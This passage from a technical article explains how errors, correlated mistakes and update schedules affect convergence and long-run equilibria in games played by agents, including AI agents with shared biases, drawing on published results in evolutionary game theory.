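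The example also covers mistakes that become rarer as they lose more payoff. Suppose action 0 always has payoff 0, and action 1 has payoff 1 if every earlier player is at 1 and −L otherwise, where L is large. A player following the logit rule then hardly ever chooses 1 by mistake, but sometimes chooses 0 by mistake, since that loses only 1. If the player wrongly chooses 0 at a rate of 3 in a million, λ is about 12.7.

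Ferraioli and Penna show how to build the game from BGP, so it isn't entirely artificial. Each network in the chain can route through the network before it or through a shared alternative provider. It prefers the chain if every earlier network uses the chain, and otherwise prefers the alternative. These preferences fit the Gao–Rexford model, a standard account of how commercial contracts between networks shape their routing. The schedule is less realistic, because one network would have to update half a million times for each update by another. The result shows that no guarantee can hold for every schedule at a fixed error rate, however small, but it leaves open whether ordinary routing schedules behave this badly.

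### How small the error rate must be

The positive result makes the schedule part of the condition. Suppose that every player is sure to move within any R consecutive steps, and that at most η players move in one step. A run of Rℓ steps then contains at least ℓ rounds and at most ηRℓ updates. The proof has three steps:

1. If none of those updates is a mistake, each round completes the next elimination, just as it does without mistakes. Play ends the run at the equilibrium.
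2. The run can therefore fail only if it contains at least one mistake.
3. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. With ηRℓ updates and a probability of at most p for each, it gives

probability of failure ≤ ηRℓp.

To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough that p ≤ δ/(ηRℓ).

If the schedule is random, a player may also miss its turn by bad luck. Ferraioli and Penna deal with this by allowing more time for each round, until the chance of missing anyone is small enough. This adds a factor of log ℓ. In their full theorem, play reaches the equilibrium within a number of steps of order Rℓ log ℓ, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

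p ≤ c/(ηRℓ log ℓ),

where c is a constant that depends on δ.

Play is also at the equilibrium at each later moment with probability at least 1 − ηRℓp, because a run can start from any combination of actions, so the same argument applies to the last Rℓ steps before that moment. These games have only one equilibrium, so play can't settle on a different one.

For the chain game with 21 players, ℓ is 21 and η is 1. The two schedules below differ only in the order of moves.

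| Schedule | R | Highest p the bound allows for δ = 10% | Cycles that end at the equilibrium when p is 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation (1, 2, …, 21) | 21 | 1 in 4,410 | 99.99% |
| Recursive sequence | 1,048,576 | about 1 in 220 million | 4.3% |

The bound is conservative for both schedules. In each, the players make their first moves in the order of the eliminations, so one cycle without mistakes is enough to reach the equilibrium, but the bound assumes it could take 21. In fixed rotation, 90% of cycles would still end at the equilibrium at an error rate of 0.5%, and in the recursive sequence, at a rate of about 1 in 10 million. Both rates are about 22 times what the bound permits.

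When AI agents err at easily observable rates, the guarantee covers only small systems. If p is 1% and we accept a 10% chance of failure, ηRℓ can't exceed 10. It is nine for three players who take turns in a game with three eliminations. A thousand networks that take turns in a routing game with a thousand eliminations would need an error rate of at most one in ten million. Larger systems may well converge at higher error rates, as the rotation example does, but this proof doesn't show that.

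### What correlation does to the proof

Ferraioli and Penna don't discuss correlation between players' mistakes, but their proof extends easily to correlated mistakes. This extension is derived here and is not one of their theorems. The union bound in the proof adds probabilities, so it holds whether or not the events are independent. The proof needs only that each update has a probability of at most p of being a mistake, given everything that happened before it. Two players who move in the same step may therefore err independently, always together or never together.

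If 10 players all move at once in a game with 10 eliminations, a run takes 10 rounds and contains 100 updates. With p = 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 100 × 0.001 = 10%.

| How mistakes within a round are linked | Chance that a run contains any mistake |
|---|---|
| At most one player slips per round | 9.6% |
| Independent | 9.5% |
| All ten slip together | 1.0% |

Independent mistakes are close to the worst case. Positive correlation packs the same number of mistakes into fewer rounds, and because one mistake is enough to spoil a run, this makes a clean run more likely. Correlation had the opposite effect in the earlier example of the risky action, where a player had to weigh the chance of a joint error in advance. In best-response dynamics, players react to what the others have actually done.

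A joint mistake moves play further from the equilibrium than a single one. In a game solvable by elimination, this doesn't lengthen the worst-case recovery, because ℓ rounds without mistakes are enough from any starting point. A joint mistake may still do more damage before play recovers, as with the ten firms whose software errs in the same direction.

Correlation over time requires more care, because past events can then change the probability of the next mistake, as when a common shock lasts for many rounds. Suppose the ten players normally err with probability 0.0005, but with probability 0.05 during a shock, which is in force 1% of the time. Their average error rate is still about 0.001. If errors are otherwise independent and a shock covers whole runs, about 4.9% of normal runs contain a mistake, against 99.4% of runs during a shock. Over all runs the figure is 5.8%, which is lower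 than the 9.5% for players with a steady error rate. If the timing of shocks doesn't depend on play, the bound holds on average over all runs, but not for runs during a shock.

Clustering can preserve convergence even in the chain game under its worst schedule. At 3 mistakes per million moves, the 21 players make about three mistakes per cycle, and few cycles have none. If the same mistakes came in short bursts of 100, only about 3% of cycles would contain a burst.

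Contagion within a single run doesn't change the bound. If one agent's false report makes four others err, the first mistake has already spoiled the run. But if the false report stays in the agents' records, they begin the next run likely to err again, and p no longer describes them.

### Mistakes that return with the situation

A shared bias can break the condition on history completely. Suppose all players in the 21-player chain game run the same model, which best-responds in every situation except one. When all 20 other players are at 1, it chooses 0.

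Player 21 now chooses 0 whenever it moves. If any earlier player is at 0, that is the best response, and if all of them are at 1, the flaw makes it choose 0 anyway. The other 20 players therefore never again see all the others at 1, so they best-respond and settle at 1. Play reaches a state with those 20 players at 1 and player 21 at 0, and stays there under any schedule. This isn't an equilibrium, because player 21 would gain by moving to 1, but it makes the same mistake at every turn.

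Testing would probably miss this flaw. Each player can face 2²⁰ combinations of the others' actions, and the model errs in one of them. A test on randomly drawn combinations would put the error rate at about one in a million, well below the one in 4,410 allowed by the bound for players in fixed rotation. But best-response dynamics lead the players straight towards the equilibrium, which is where this model fails.

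Replacing player 21 with an agent that lacks the flaw would only partly help. Play would then reach the equilibrium, but player 1 would see all the others at 1 and switch to 0 at its next move. The others would follow one by one before everyone returned to 1. If the players moved in fixed rotation, play would be at the equilibrium after one move in every 42.

Applying the theorem to agents that may share a bias would require knowing their error rate at the equilibrium and in the situations leading to it.

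### Whether following the protocol still pays when players err

Mistakes can also give a player a reason to abandon the protocol. Ferraioli and Penna show this with a game that has a clear outcome, (top, left). When their free parameter c is 4, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: top | 6, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |

Player 1 always prefers top, and player 2 then prefers left. If nobody errs, player 2 gets 1 and can't do better. Now suppose that a random player moves at each step and that both follow the logit rule with λ = 1. In the long run, play spends about 66.4% of the time at (top, left) and 9.0% at (bottom, right), the only two outcomes that pay player 2 anything. Player 2 therefore earns about

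0.664 × 1 + 0.090 × 4 ≈ 1.02.

If player 2 plays right at every turn instead, player 1 chooses bottom by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 26.9%. Player 2's expected payoff is then 0.269 × 4, or about 1.08, which is slightly more than player 2 gets by following the protocol.

Player 2 gains by reducing how much player 1 loses from a mistake. When player 2 plays left, player 1 loses 6 by choosing bottom and does so only about once in 400 moves. When player 2 plays right, the same mistake loses only 1, so player 1 makes it more than a quarter of the time.

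An error rate of 26.9% is very high, but a larger prize has the same effect at a lower rate. Let c be the prize and p the chance that player 1 errs when player 2 is at right. Always playing right earns player 2 an average of pc, and Ferraioli and Penna show that this beats following the protocol whenever c is at least 1/p. At an error rate of 1%, a prize of 100 is enough. So however rare mistakes are, some game with a clear outcome gives a player a reason to deviate.

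To exclude such cases, Ferraioli and Penna require the equilibrium to be better for each player by a sufficient margin. Write u for player i's payoff at the equilibrium, u* for i's highest payoff anywhere in the game, and v for i's highest payoff in the game that remains when i's own actions first come up for removal. All payoffs are non-negative, p satisfies the bound for convergence, and play lasts long enough to converge. The condition is then

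u ≥ (2δu* + v)/(1 − 2δ).

No game with a positive equilibrium payoff can meet this condition as printed. The maximum v includes the equilibrium, so v is at least u, and the right-hand side is always larger than the left. In their informal summary, Ferraioli and Penna compare the equilibrium only with the other outcomes. Some games can meet that version, but the proof doesn't cover it, because a player who deviates now and then may still spend most of the time at the equilibrium.

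The proof does establish an approximate version. A player who follows the protocol earns at least (1 − 2δ)u. A player who deviates can't stop the earlier eliminations, so play leaves the remaining game with probability at most 2δ, and the player earns at most u + 2δu*. The gain from deviating is therefore at most

2δ(u + u*).

For δ = 1%, u = 1 and u* = 4, a player can gain at most 0.10. If u* is 100, the limit on the gain rises to 2.02, about twice the equilibrium payoff, which offers little protection. The approximate guarantee is useful only when no player could receive a payoff far above the equilibrium one.

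This argument also uses the union bound, so it too allows the other players to err together, but it needs their error rate to stay below p whatever the deviating player does. A shared bias can break this condition, because a player who knows which situation confuses its rivals can steer play towards it. In the earlier bank example, fraudsters who find a phrase that all five agents misread have an incentive to keep using it.

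### Games that elimination only shrinks

In many games, elimination removes some actions but leaves several outcomes. Ferraioli and Penna prove that play then enters the smaller game that remains and, if mistakes are rare enough, behaves much as it would if the removed actions did not exist. If an event takes τ steps to occur in the smaller game, p must meet the earlier bound and also be small compared with 1/(ητ). Otherwise, a mistake is likely to take play out of the smaller game before the event occurs.

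The error rate and the payoffs may not be enough to determine what happens inside the smaller game. The order of moves can decide it, as in the corridor game. Even how players break ties can matter, as Ferraioli and Penna show with this game.

| | Player 2: 0 | Player 2: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, player 1 plays 1 and player 2 plays 0. Player 1 is indifferent there because both of its actions give it a payoff of 0. If players keep their current action when they face a tie, play reaches this equilibrium and stays. If they break ties by tossing a coin, player 1 eventually moves to 0. Player 2 then switches to 1, player 1 follows it to 1, player 2 returns to 0, and the cycle starts again, all without either player making a mistake.

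When the smaller game is well understood, the result also helps describe the larger one. Ferraioli and Penna apply it to a game based on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. Each page's owner chooses which pages to link to and wants the highest possible rank. In a slightly modified version of this game, linking to nothing is never a best response under a suitable rule for ties, so elimination leaves a game in which every page has at least one outgoing link. This smaller game is a potential game, although the full game isn't, so a known formula gives the long-run behaviour of logit players in it. At high λ, the same formula approximately describes their long-run behaviour in the full game.

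## Proofs about simultaneous moves, and when mistakes help

When nobody errs, best-response play in a game solvable by elimination reaches the equilibrium under any schedule. In many other games, whether play settles depends on the schedule. Mistakes can move play out of an equilibrium, but they can also end a cycle that error-free players would never leave. Whether mistakes end a cycle depends heavily on whether the players err separately or together.

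### Two robots that move at once

Without mistakes, two robots on opposite sides of the corridor settle after one move if they take turns, but swap sides forever if both update at every step.

Now let each robot err with probability exactly p at each update. The results below follow directly from the rules of the game.

Robots that move one at a time match a share 1 − p of the time, or 95% when p is 5%.

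If they move simultaneously and err independently, a mismatch continues when neither errs (they swap) and also when both err (they stay put). It ends only when exactly one errs, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

At p = 5%, a mismatched pair has a 9.5% chance per step that exactly one robot errs, which restores the match, so a mismatch lasts 10.5 steps on average. A single error also breaks a match, with the same probability, so over a long run the robots match only half the time, however small p is. Greater accuracy only makes the spells of matching and mismatching longer, averaging about 500 steps each at p = 0.1%.

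If the robots' mistakes always coincide, one robot never errs without the other, so a mismatch never ends and a match never breaks. If each robot errs with probability p and their mistakes have correlation ρ, the probability that exactly one errs in a given step is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 and p = 5%, a mismatch lasts 105 steps on average.

The effect of a shared error depends on what kind of error it is, though. The calculation assumes that a shared error makes both robots misjudge which side is better. Suppose instead that they are otherwise accurate, but a common fault sends both to the left in 5% of steps. The fault ends a mismatch by putting both robots on the same side, and it can't break a match because it moves both. An initial mismatch therefore lasts 20 steps on average and never returns. In a coordination game, a shared fault that pushes both players towards the same action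 helps them coordinate.

*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves the corresponding result for players who all update at once by the logit rule, with independent errors. In a two-player coordination game that favours neither action, all four combinations of actions are equally likely in the long run, for any λ. The time for the starting point's effect to fade grows in proportion to exp(λΔ), where Δ is the payoff a player loses by failing to match. Since exp(λΔ) is roughly 1/p, this agrees with the calculation above.

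They also found that the average number of players choosing each action is the same whether players move simultaneously or one at a time. This holds in any network of two-player potential games where the players form two groups and interact only across them. In the robot example, an average of one robot is on the left under either schedule, but the robots block each other half the time when they move simultaneously. An operator who monitored only the average number of agents using each action would miss the blocking.

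Games in which players want to differ have the same problem. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, in *Logit dynamics for strategic games*, analyse the game of chicken, where two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who passes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each gets −1 if both pass. When one randomly chosen driver updates at a time and λ = 3, the drivers' combined payoff averages 0.91, and the maximum is 1. If both update at once, the four combinations of passing and stopping become equally likely, as in the corridor, and the average falls to 0.

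### A crowd choosing between two routes

Suppose 100 agents choose between two routes, and an agent's delay equals the number of agents on its route. All agents see the last round's counts and update simultaneously. Researchers have given language models similar road-choice games.

An even split is a strict equilibrium, since an agent who switched would raise its delay from 50 to 51. But if the split is 60–40, the 60 agents on the fuller route all switch while the other 40 stay, so all 100 end up on the same route. From then on, they all switch routes every round, and each has a delay of 100 instead of 50.

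Mistakes that all the agents make together can't end this swing. If everyone wrongly picks the fuller route, the crowd stays where it is for one more round. A shared fault that sends everyone to one particular route doesn't help either, because these agents need to split up between the routes.

Independent mistakes help, but far less than they help two robots. At p = 5%, about five agents fail to follow the crowd in each round, so the counts swing between roughly 95–5 and 5–95, and the average delay falls only from 100 to about 91. Reaching the even split from 100–0 would require exactly half the agents to err in the same round, which has a probability below 1 in 10³⁷.

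### Letting only some agents move

A simple remedy is inertia. At each step, each agent updates with some probability a and otherwise keeps its current action. In the corridor without mistakes, a mismatch ends as soon as exactly one robot updates, which takes two steps on average at a = ½. The robots then stay matched.

Inertia also works when the robots err. The table gives the long-run share of time in which they match, with p = 5%.

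| Schedule | Independent mistakes | Mistakes that always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 95% | 95% |
| Both at every step | 50% | 0% or 100%, depending on the start |
| Each with probability ½ | 91% | 95% |

With inertia, robots that share every mistake do slightly better than robots that err independently. Their errors still coincide, but usually only one robot is moving, so the other's error has no effect. When both move, a shared error keeps a match intact.

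In the route game, the size of the swing depends on a. Let x be the share of agents on the fuller route. A fraction a of them leaves, so x(1 − a) remain and the other route now has 1 − x(1 − a). The same pattern repeats with the routes reversed when this equals x, which gives

x = 1/(2 − a).

For a = 10%, a crowd of 100 on one route shrinks on average to 90, 81, 73, 66, 59, 53 and then 48, after which the swing is small. The last column shows the probability that one step produces an exactly even split, which ends the process.

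| Chance that an agent updates | Typical split | Chance of reaching 50–50 in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100–0 | 0 |
| 50% | 67–33 | about 2 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 53–47 | 12% |

Even before play reaches the equilibrium, a 53–47 split gives an average delay of 50.2, so most of the harm has already gone.

Penna and Viennot (2016), in *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, worked out how rarely players must update for play to converge quickly. They consider players on a network who want to match their neighbours. A player switches only if more than half of its neighbours disagree with it, so a lone switch always reduces the number of disagreeing pairs. But if a neighbour who disagrees with it switches at the same moment, the two still disagree. If no player has more than d neighbours and each updates with probability below 1/d, the expected number of a player's neighbours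 who switch is below one. Each step then reduces disagreement on average, and the expected time to converge is polynomial in the size of the network.

The limit on the update probability has to fall as the number of neighbours grows. Penna and Viennot prove that for any fixed update probability, there are networks and starting points for which the expected time to converge is exponential in the number of players. In their example, the players form two groups of equal size, and each player wants to match everyone in the other group. The equation they use for this example also gives the typical share 1/(2 − a) in the route game.

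They extend the positive result to networks with a different potential game on each link. The route game is one such game, because an agent's delay is one plus the number of others it fails to avoid. With 99 others to avoid, the theorem covers update probabilities below about 0.5%. At that rate, only about one agent in the crowd moves every two steps. The example with a = 10% settles well enough at 20 times that rate, although a crowd of 1,000 updating at the same 10% would typically take a couple of hundred steps to split exactly evenly.

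Agents that can communicate may not need to be so slow. In another version of the matching game, players tell their neighbours when they want to switch. Each player who wants to switch then does so with a probability inversely proportional to the number of disagreeing neighbours who also want to switch. In one family of networks with n players, this reduces the time to converge from order n^1.5 to order n.

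All these remedies require each agent to make its own random draw. If a single coin toss decides whether all the agents update, they still move together, only less often. Copies of one model that use the same random seed on the same input could move together for the same reason. Giving each agent a separately seeded random-number generator would prevent this.

### Randomness in the choice itself

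Agents can also update at every step but randomise over the routes. Let each of N agents follow the logit rule with its own draw. If the shares on the two routes differ by m, an agent moves to the emptier one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λNm)), ignoring its own small effect on the delay. The average difference in the next round is then

m′ = −tanh(λNm/2).

The minus sign means the fuller route becomes the emptier one. If λN is below 2, the difference shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, it settles into a permanent oscillation.

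With 100 agents and λ = 0.01, a split of 90–10 becomes 31–69, then 59–41, 45–55 and 52–48 on average. With λ = 0.05, even a small imbalance grows until the split alternates between about 99–1 and 1–99. Yet agents with λ = 0.05 don't seem especially precise, since facing a 60–40 split they choose the emptier route only 73% of the time, compared with 55% at λ = 0.01.

Here mistakes prevent the cycle, and a more accurate model makes the group's behaviour worse. However, agents need to err often. A designer who can choose between the remedies would probably prefer inertia, which damps the swing without making any agent pick a route it knows to be slower.

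### How the schedule changes logit play

When players in a potential game follow the logit rule and move one at a time, play concentrates on the outcomes with the highest potential as λ grows. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, asked how far such results depend on who moves when. They characterised the stochastically stable outcomes for any rule about who may update together. These are the outcomes that keep a positive share of long-run time as mistakes become vanishingly rare.

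Their method assigns each possible step a "waste", which is the total payoff that the updating players give up by not choosing best responses. At high λ, a step with waste W has a probability of order exp(−λW). For each outcome, the method finds the tree of permitted steps that connects every other outcome to it with the least total waste. The stochastically stable outcomes are those for which this minimum is lowest.

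Suppose a robot in the corridor game loses 1 when it fails to match the other. If both robots always update, a step between a match and a mismatch has a waste of 1 in either direction. The best tree for each of the four combinations then has a total waste of 2, so all four are stochastically stable. If either robot may also move alone, it can repair a mismatch with no waste. The total falls to 1 for both matched combinations and stays at 2 for the mismatched ones, so only the matched combinations are stochastically stable.

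Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, turned this into a general result with two conditions:

- The game must be weakly acyclic, meaning that from any starting point, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium.
- The schedule must be "regular", meaning that each player has some chance of being the only one to update.

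Under these conditions, every stochastically stable outcome is a strict equilibrium. Inertia satisfies the condition on the schedule, but having every agent update at every step does not.

The same paper corrects the 2010 one, which claimed convergence to equilibria for a broad class of games without excluding ties. A small game shows why ties matter.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
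| Player 1: A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1: B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

At (A, A), each player is indifferent between A and B. If both may update at once, both can move to B without either making a mistake, so (B, B) is stochastically stable even though it is not an equilibrium. If both update at every step and toss a coin when indifferent, they spend one-ninth of their time at (B, B). If players move one at a time, they never return to (B, B) unless someone errs.

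Ties can have the same effect in the route game. Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, considers jobs that choose among m identical machines, where every group of jobs has some chance of updating together. If there is one job fewer than an even division would require, every allocation is stochastically stable, including all jobs on one machine. The proof moves the crowd in three steps, none of which involves a mistake:

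1. All jobs on a fuller machine move to an emptier one.
2. The machine they left is now empty, so every job moves there.
3. With the other machines now empty, each job moves to whichever machine the target allocation requires, or stays.

This result applies with 99 agents on two routes, so no outcome is ruled out. With 100 agents, the even split is a strict equilibrium, and Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's theorem leaves only even splits, which are the best outcomes.

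In practice the difference is much smaller. At a split of 50–49, the 50 agents on the fuller route are indifferent. If each updates with probability 10% and then tosses a coin to choose a route, the chance that all 50 switch at once is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Stochastic stability requires a positive share of time, but that share can be too small to observe.

This affects how to read Penna's comparison of worst cases. With ten machines, the busiest machine at an ordinary Nash equilibrium can carry up to about 1.8 times the best possible load. Noisy logit play lowers that limit to 1.5 if jobs move one at a time, but raises it to 10 if any group of jobs can move together.

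In some games, the schedule doesn't affect which outcome survives. *Robust stochastic stability* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2015) proves this for symmetric games in which each player has two actions and an action becomes more attractive as more players use it. In these games, logit play selects the outcomes with the highest potential under any schedule the paper considers. Many technology-adoption games have this form, but the two-route game doesn't, because a route becomes less attractive as more agents use it.

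### When mistakes speed up coordination

Penna also gives a case in which noise removes bad equilibria even when groups move together. Players travel between the same two points, and each chooses one of several links and splits its cost with the others who use it. Everyone may get stuck on an expensive link, because a player who left would pay the full cost of another. With n players, this equilibrium can cost up to n times the optimum. But if one link is cheapest, the only stochastically stable outcome is for everyone to use it. The result doesn't hold for every network in which players start from different places.

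That result is about the very long run. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez, in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, show that a little noise can also help quickly, but their agents don't play best responses. Their example is a fleet of drones choosing a radio channel. Two drones can communicate only on the same channel, and some channels work better than others. An updating drone tries every channel once, each time with a different randomly chosen partner, and adopts whichever gave the best result, breaking ties at random. With a small probability ε, it ignores the test and picks any channel.

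Suppose there are two channels, worth 1 and 2, and a share x of the drones use the better one. A drone that tests the better channel meets one of its users with probability x and then adopts it. If both tests fail, which has probability x(1 − x), the drone adopts it half the time. Apart from the small effect of ε, the share therefore grows at a rate of

½x(1 − x).

This is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The formula predicts that the better channel's share will grow from 10% to 99% after about 13.6 updates per drone. Izquierdo and colleagues calculated an average of fewer than 14 updates per drone for fleets of at least 100 with ε = 0.001, and found that the fleet then spends over 95% of its time within one percentage point of full coordination. Best-responding drones that started at 10% would move to the worse channel, because it earns 0.9 on average there and the better one earns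 0.2.

So convergence comes mostly from the testing rule. When everyone is on the worse channel, the noise supplies the better channel's first users, since no test can succeed on a channel that nobody uses. The noise also lets the fleet adapt if a different channel becomes the best.

The proof requires a large population, low noise, and payoffs that meet two conditions. Matching on the best action must give a higher payoff than any other action can give. The best action's payoff against a different action must also be high enough, which is automatic if all mismatches give the same payoff. In simulations, Izquierdo and colleagues also found fast coordination with synchronous updating and on several kinds of network.

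Their proof also relies on drones experimenting independently. If every drone instead experimented at the same moment and picked the same random channel, the whole fleet would switch together, leaving no drone on another channel for the others to discover. With two channels, the fleet would spend half its time on the worse one.

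## Proofs about which outcome lasts under permanent noise

If mistakes never stop, no equilibrium is permanent. In a game with several equilibria, play keeps moving between them. In the early 1990s, economists worked out where play spends most of its time by counting how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium. Their answer is precise, but it depends on agents making mistakes independently, and even a very rare event that makes everyone err at once can overturn it.

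### Counting mistakes

Foster and Young introduced stochastic stability in 1990 (Miękisz, 2018, *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*). An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of long-run time as the mistake probability p goes to zero. If leaving an equilibrium takes m mistakes, the chance of leaving is of order p^m. So when there are two equilibria and p is tiny, the one that takes more mistakes to leave is far harder to leave and gets nearly all the long-run time.

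Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use the following game to explain the method.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: action 1 | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: action 2 | 4, 0 | 6, 6 |

Suppose ten players each choose one action per period and use it against each of the other nine. They choose simultaneously, each playing the best response to what the others did in the previous period. A mistake means choosing the opposite action.

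If k of the nine others choose action 2, action 1 earns 8(9 − k) and action 2 earns 4(9 − k) + 6k, so action 2 is better when k is at least 4. The game has two strict equilibria, "all play 1" and "all play 2", and everyone prefers the first.

Leaving "all play 1" takes four simultaneous mistakes. After three, everyone still does best with action 1, so the three who erred return to it. After four, the six players who didn't err each see four others on action 2, so they switch to it. The four who erred see only three others on action 2 and switch back. Six players are now on action 2, and in the next period all ten choose it.

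Leaving "all play 2" takes seven mistakes. Six would leave four players on action 2, and the sequence just described would bring everyone back.

With independent mistakes at p = 0.01, the probabilities per period are:

- at least four of ten players err: about 2 × 10⁻⁶;
- at least seven of ten players err: about 1 × 10⁻¹².

Over a long run, play moves from the first equilibrium to the second as often as it moves back, so each equilibrium's share of time multiplied by its exit probability is the same. This gives "all play 1" about six ten-millionths of the time. As p shrinks, the exit probabilities are approximately 210p⁴ and 120p⁷, so the ratio of time spent in the second equilibrium to time spent in the first grows without limit. Only "all play 2" is stochastically stable, although everyone gets 6 per game there instead of 8.

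*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) proved the general result for large populations. In symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria of this kind, independent mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action does better against an opponent who chooses between the two actions by tossing a fair coin. Here action 2 earns 5 against such an opponent and action 1 earns 4. The risk-dominant equilibrium can also be the one with high payoffs, but the process does not favour high payoffs as such.

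Young reached a similar conclusion in the same year for players who best-respond to a random sample of recent rounds. Mistakes then don't have to be simultaneous to add up, because they stay in the record for a while. In the game above, action 2 becomes a best response once about 40% of a sample shows it, while a return to action 1 requires about 60% of a sample to show action 1. An agent that repeats one wrong choice for many rounds could fill much of the record alone, so correlation over time matters here as well as correlation between players.

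### The long-run distribution of logit play

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally likely. Under the logit rule, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and in potential games a formula gives the share of time spent at every outcome. Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credits the analysis of these games to the economist Lawrence Blume. If one randomly chosen player updates at a time, the long-run probability of an outcome s is proportional to

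exp(λΦ(s)),

where Φ is the potential.

The proof compares two outcomes, s and t, that differ only in one player's action. Moving between them in either direction requires that player to be chosen to update, which is equally likely from s and from t. Under the logit rule, the probability of then moving from s to t divided by the probability of moving back is exp(λ × the player's gain from moving to t). By the definition of a potential game, that gain is Φ(t) − Φ(s). If each outcome has a probability proportional to exp(λΦ), the flow from s to t therefore equals the flow from t to s. This holds for every such pair, so the distribution doesn't change over time.

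If each player's payoff in the ten-player game is the average over the nine opponents, the potential is 20 at "all play 1" and 30 at "all play 2". At λ = 1, a player errs about 1.8% of the time at the first equilibrium and 0.25% at the second. Play is at the second about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as often as at the first, so the logit rule favors the same equilibrium as the count of mistakes.

The outcome that lasts can differ between mistake rules. Sandholm gives an example with 100 agents who hunt either hare or stag. Hunting hare always yields 2. Hunting stag yields 7x², where x is the share of agents who hunt stag, so stag is better once x exceeds about 53%. If agents choose the worse action 5% of the time regardless of what they lose, then in the long run at least 88 of them hunt hare nearly all the time. Under the logit rule with λ = 4, all 100 hunt stag nearly all the time.

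When all mistakes are equally likely, only the number needed to leave an equilibrium matters, and leaving the hare equilibrium takes slightly more than leaving the stag equilibrium. Under the logit rule, the size of the loss from each mistake also matters. A hare hunter never loses more than 2 by switching, while a stag hunter can lose up to 5.

If s replaces 7 in the stag payoff, Sandholm's formulas give the value above which each rule selects stag.

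| How mistakes depend on the loss | Stag selected when s exceeds |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 |
| Logit rule | 6 |
| Probit rule (normally distributed misjudgements of payoffs) | about 5.4 |

The probit rule makes very harmful mistakes even rarer than the logit rule does. Sandholm proves that an equilibrium lasts under every rule in this family only if, for every amount a, the range of population shares where its action beats the other by more than a is at least as wide as the range where the other beats it by more than a. When payoffs are linear in those shares, as in the 8-and-6 game, this condition reduces to risk dominance, and all the rules select the same equilibrium. Experiments are needed to find out which rule describes people's mistakes.

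### Mistake rates that depend on the situation

All these results restrict how mistake rates vary from one situation to another. Bergin and Lipman asked what happens without this restriction. If mistakes are really experiments, players have little reason to experiment at "all play 1", where everyone already earns the highest payoff in the game, but at "all play 2" they might hope to find something better.

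Suppose players err at rate ε when at least four of the ten are on action 2, and at the lower rate ε^α otherwise. The probability of leaving "all play 1" is now of order ε^(4α), while the probability of leaving "all play 2" is still of order ε⁷. When α exceeds 7/4, the outcome that lasts switches from "all play 2" to "all play 1". In large populations the threshold for α is 3/2.

For example, if α = 2 and ε = 0.01, players at "all play 1" err once in 10,000 choices. Play is then at "all play 1" about 98% of the time, although leaving it still takes only four mistakes.

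Without mistakes, either equilibrium can last forever, so any division of time between the two is a possible long-run prediction. Bergin and Lipman prove that every such prediction is also the limit of a process with mistakes, if one chooses suitable mistake rates for each situation and lets them all go to zero. Their theorem covers any finite game and almost any description of how mistakes affect play, and it does not require different players' mistakes to be independent.

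With two equilibria, the idea of the proof is easy to see:

1. Fix the sum of the mistake rates at the two equilibria at some small number.
2. If "all play 1" has a rate of zero, play eventually gets stuck there. If "all play 2" has a rate of zero, play gets stuck there instead.
3. As one shifts the total gradually from one equilibrium to the other, the long-run shares change continuously, so they pass through every possible division.
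4. This works however small the total is.

For more than two equilibria, a fixed-point theorem replaces the third step.

Error rates that differ only by a constant factor don't change which outcome lasts in the limit of rare mistakes. If players always err 37 times as often at "all play 2" as at "all play 1", the probabilities of leaving them still have orders p⁷ and p⁴, so "all play 2" lasts once p is small enough. But when the error rate at "all play 2" is 1%, the factor of 37 makes the two exits about equally likely, and play spends roughly equal time at each outcome. Here too, a theorem about vanishing mistakes can mislead at a 1% error rate.

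If AI agents share a bias that applies at "all play 2", they leave that state immediately, so we can't use the count of seven mistakes to predict how long it lasts.

Experience can also make mistake rates differ between situations. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Blume in which agents err less in a situation the more often they have visited it. Situations that happen to be common early then become harder to leave, and several long-run outcomes are again possible.

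### Players who control their own mistakes

van Damme and Weibull replied that Bergin and Lipman's reversal depends on rates that a reasonable theory of mistakes may not produce. In their model, as noted earlier, players put more effort into avoiding mistakes that would lose them more.

In the 8-and-6 game, a player who errs at "all play 1" gets 4 instead of 8 from each opponent, while one who errs at "all play 2" gets 0 instead of 6. Players lose more from the second mistake, so they make it less often. "All play 2" is also the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave.

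This is true of every symmetric two-action coordination game. Write a and d for the payoffs when both players choose A or both choose B, b for the payoff to A against B, and c for the payoff to B against A. A is risk-dominant when

a + b > c + d,

which rearranges to a − c > d − b. The left side is what a mistake loses when everyone plays A, and the right side is what it loses when everyone plays B.

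In one version of the model, the mistake rate is roughly inversely proportional to the loss. If players err 1% of the time at "all play 1", they err about 0.67% of the time at "all play 2". Seven simultaneous mistakes are then about 17 times rarer than they would be at a constant 1% rate.

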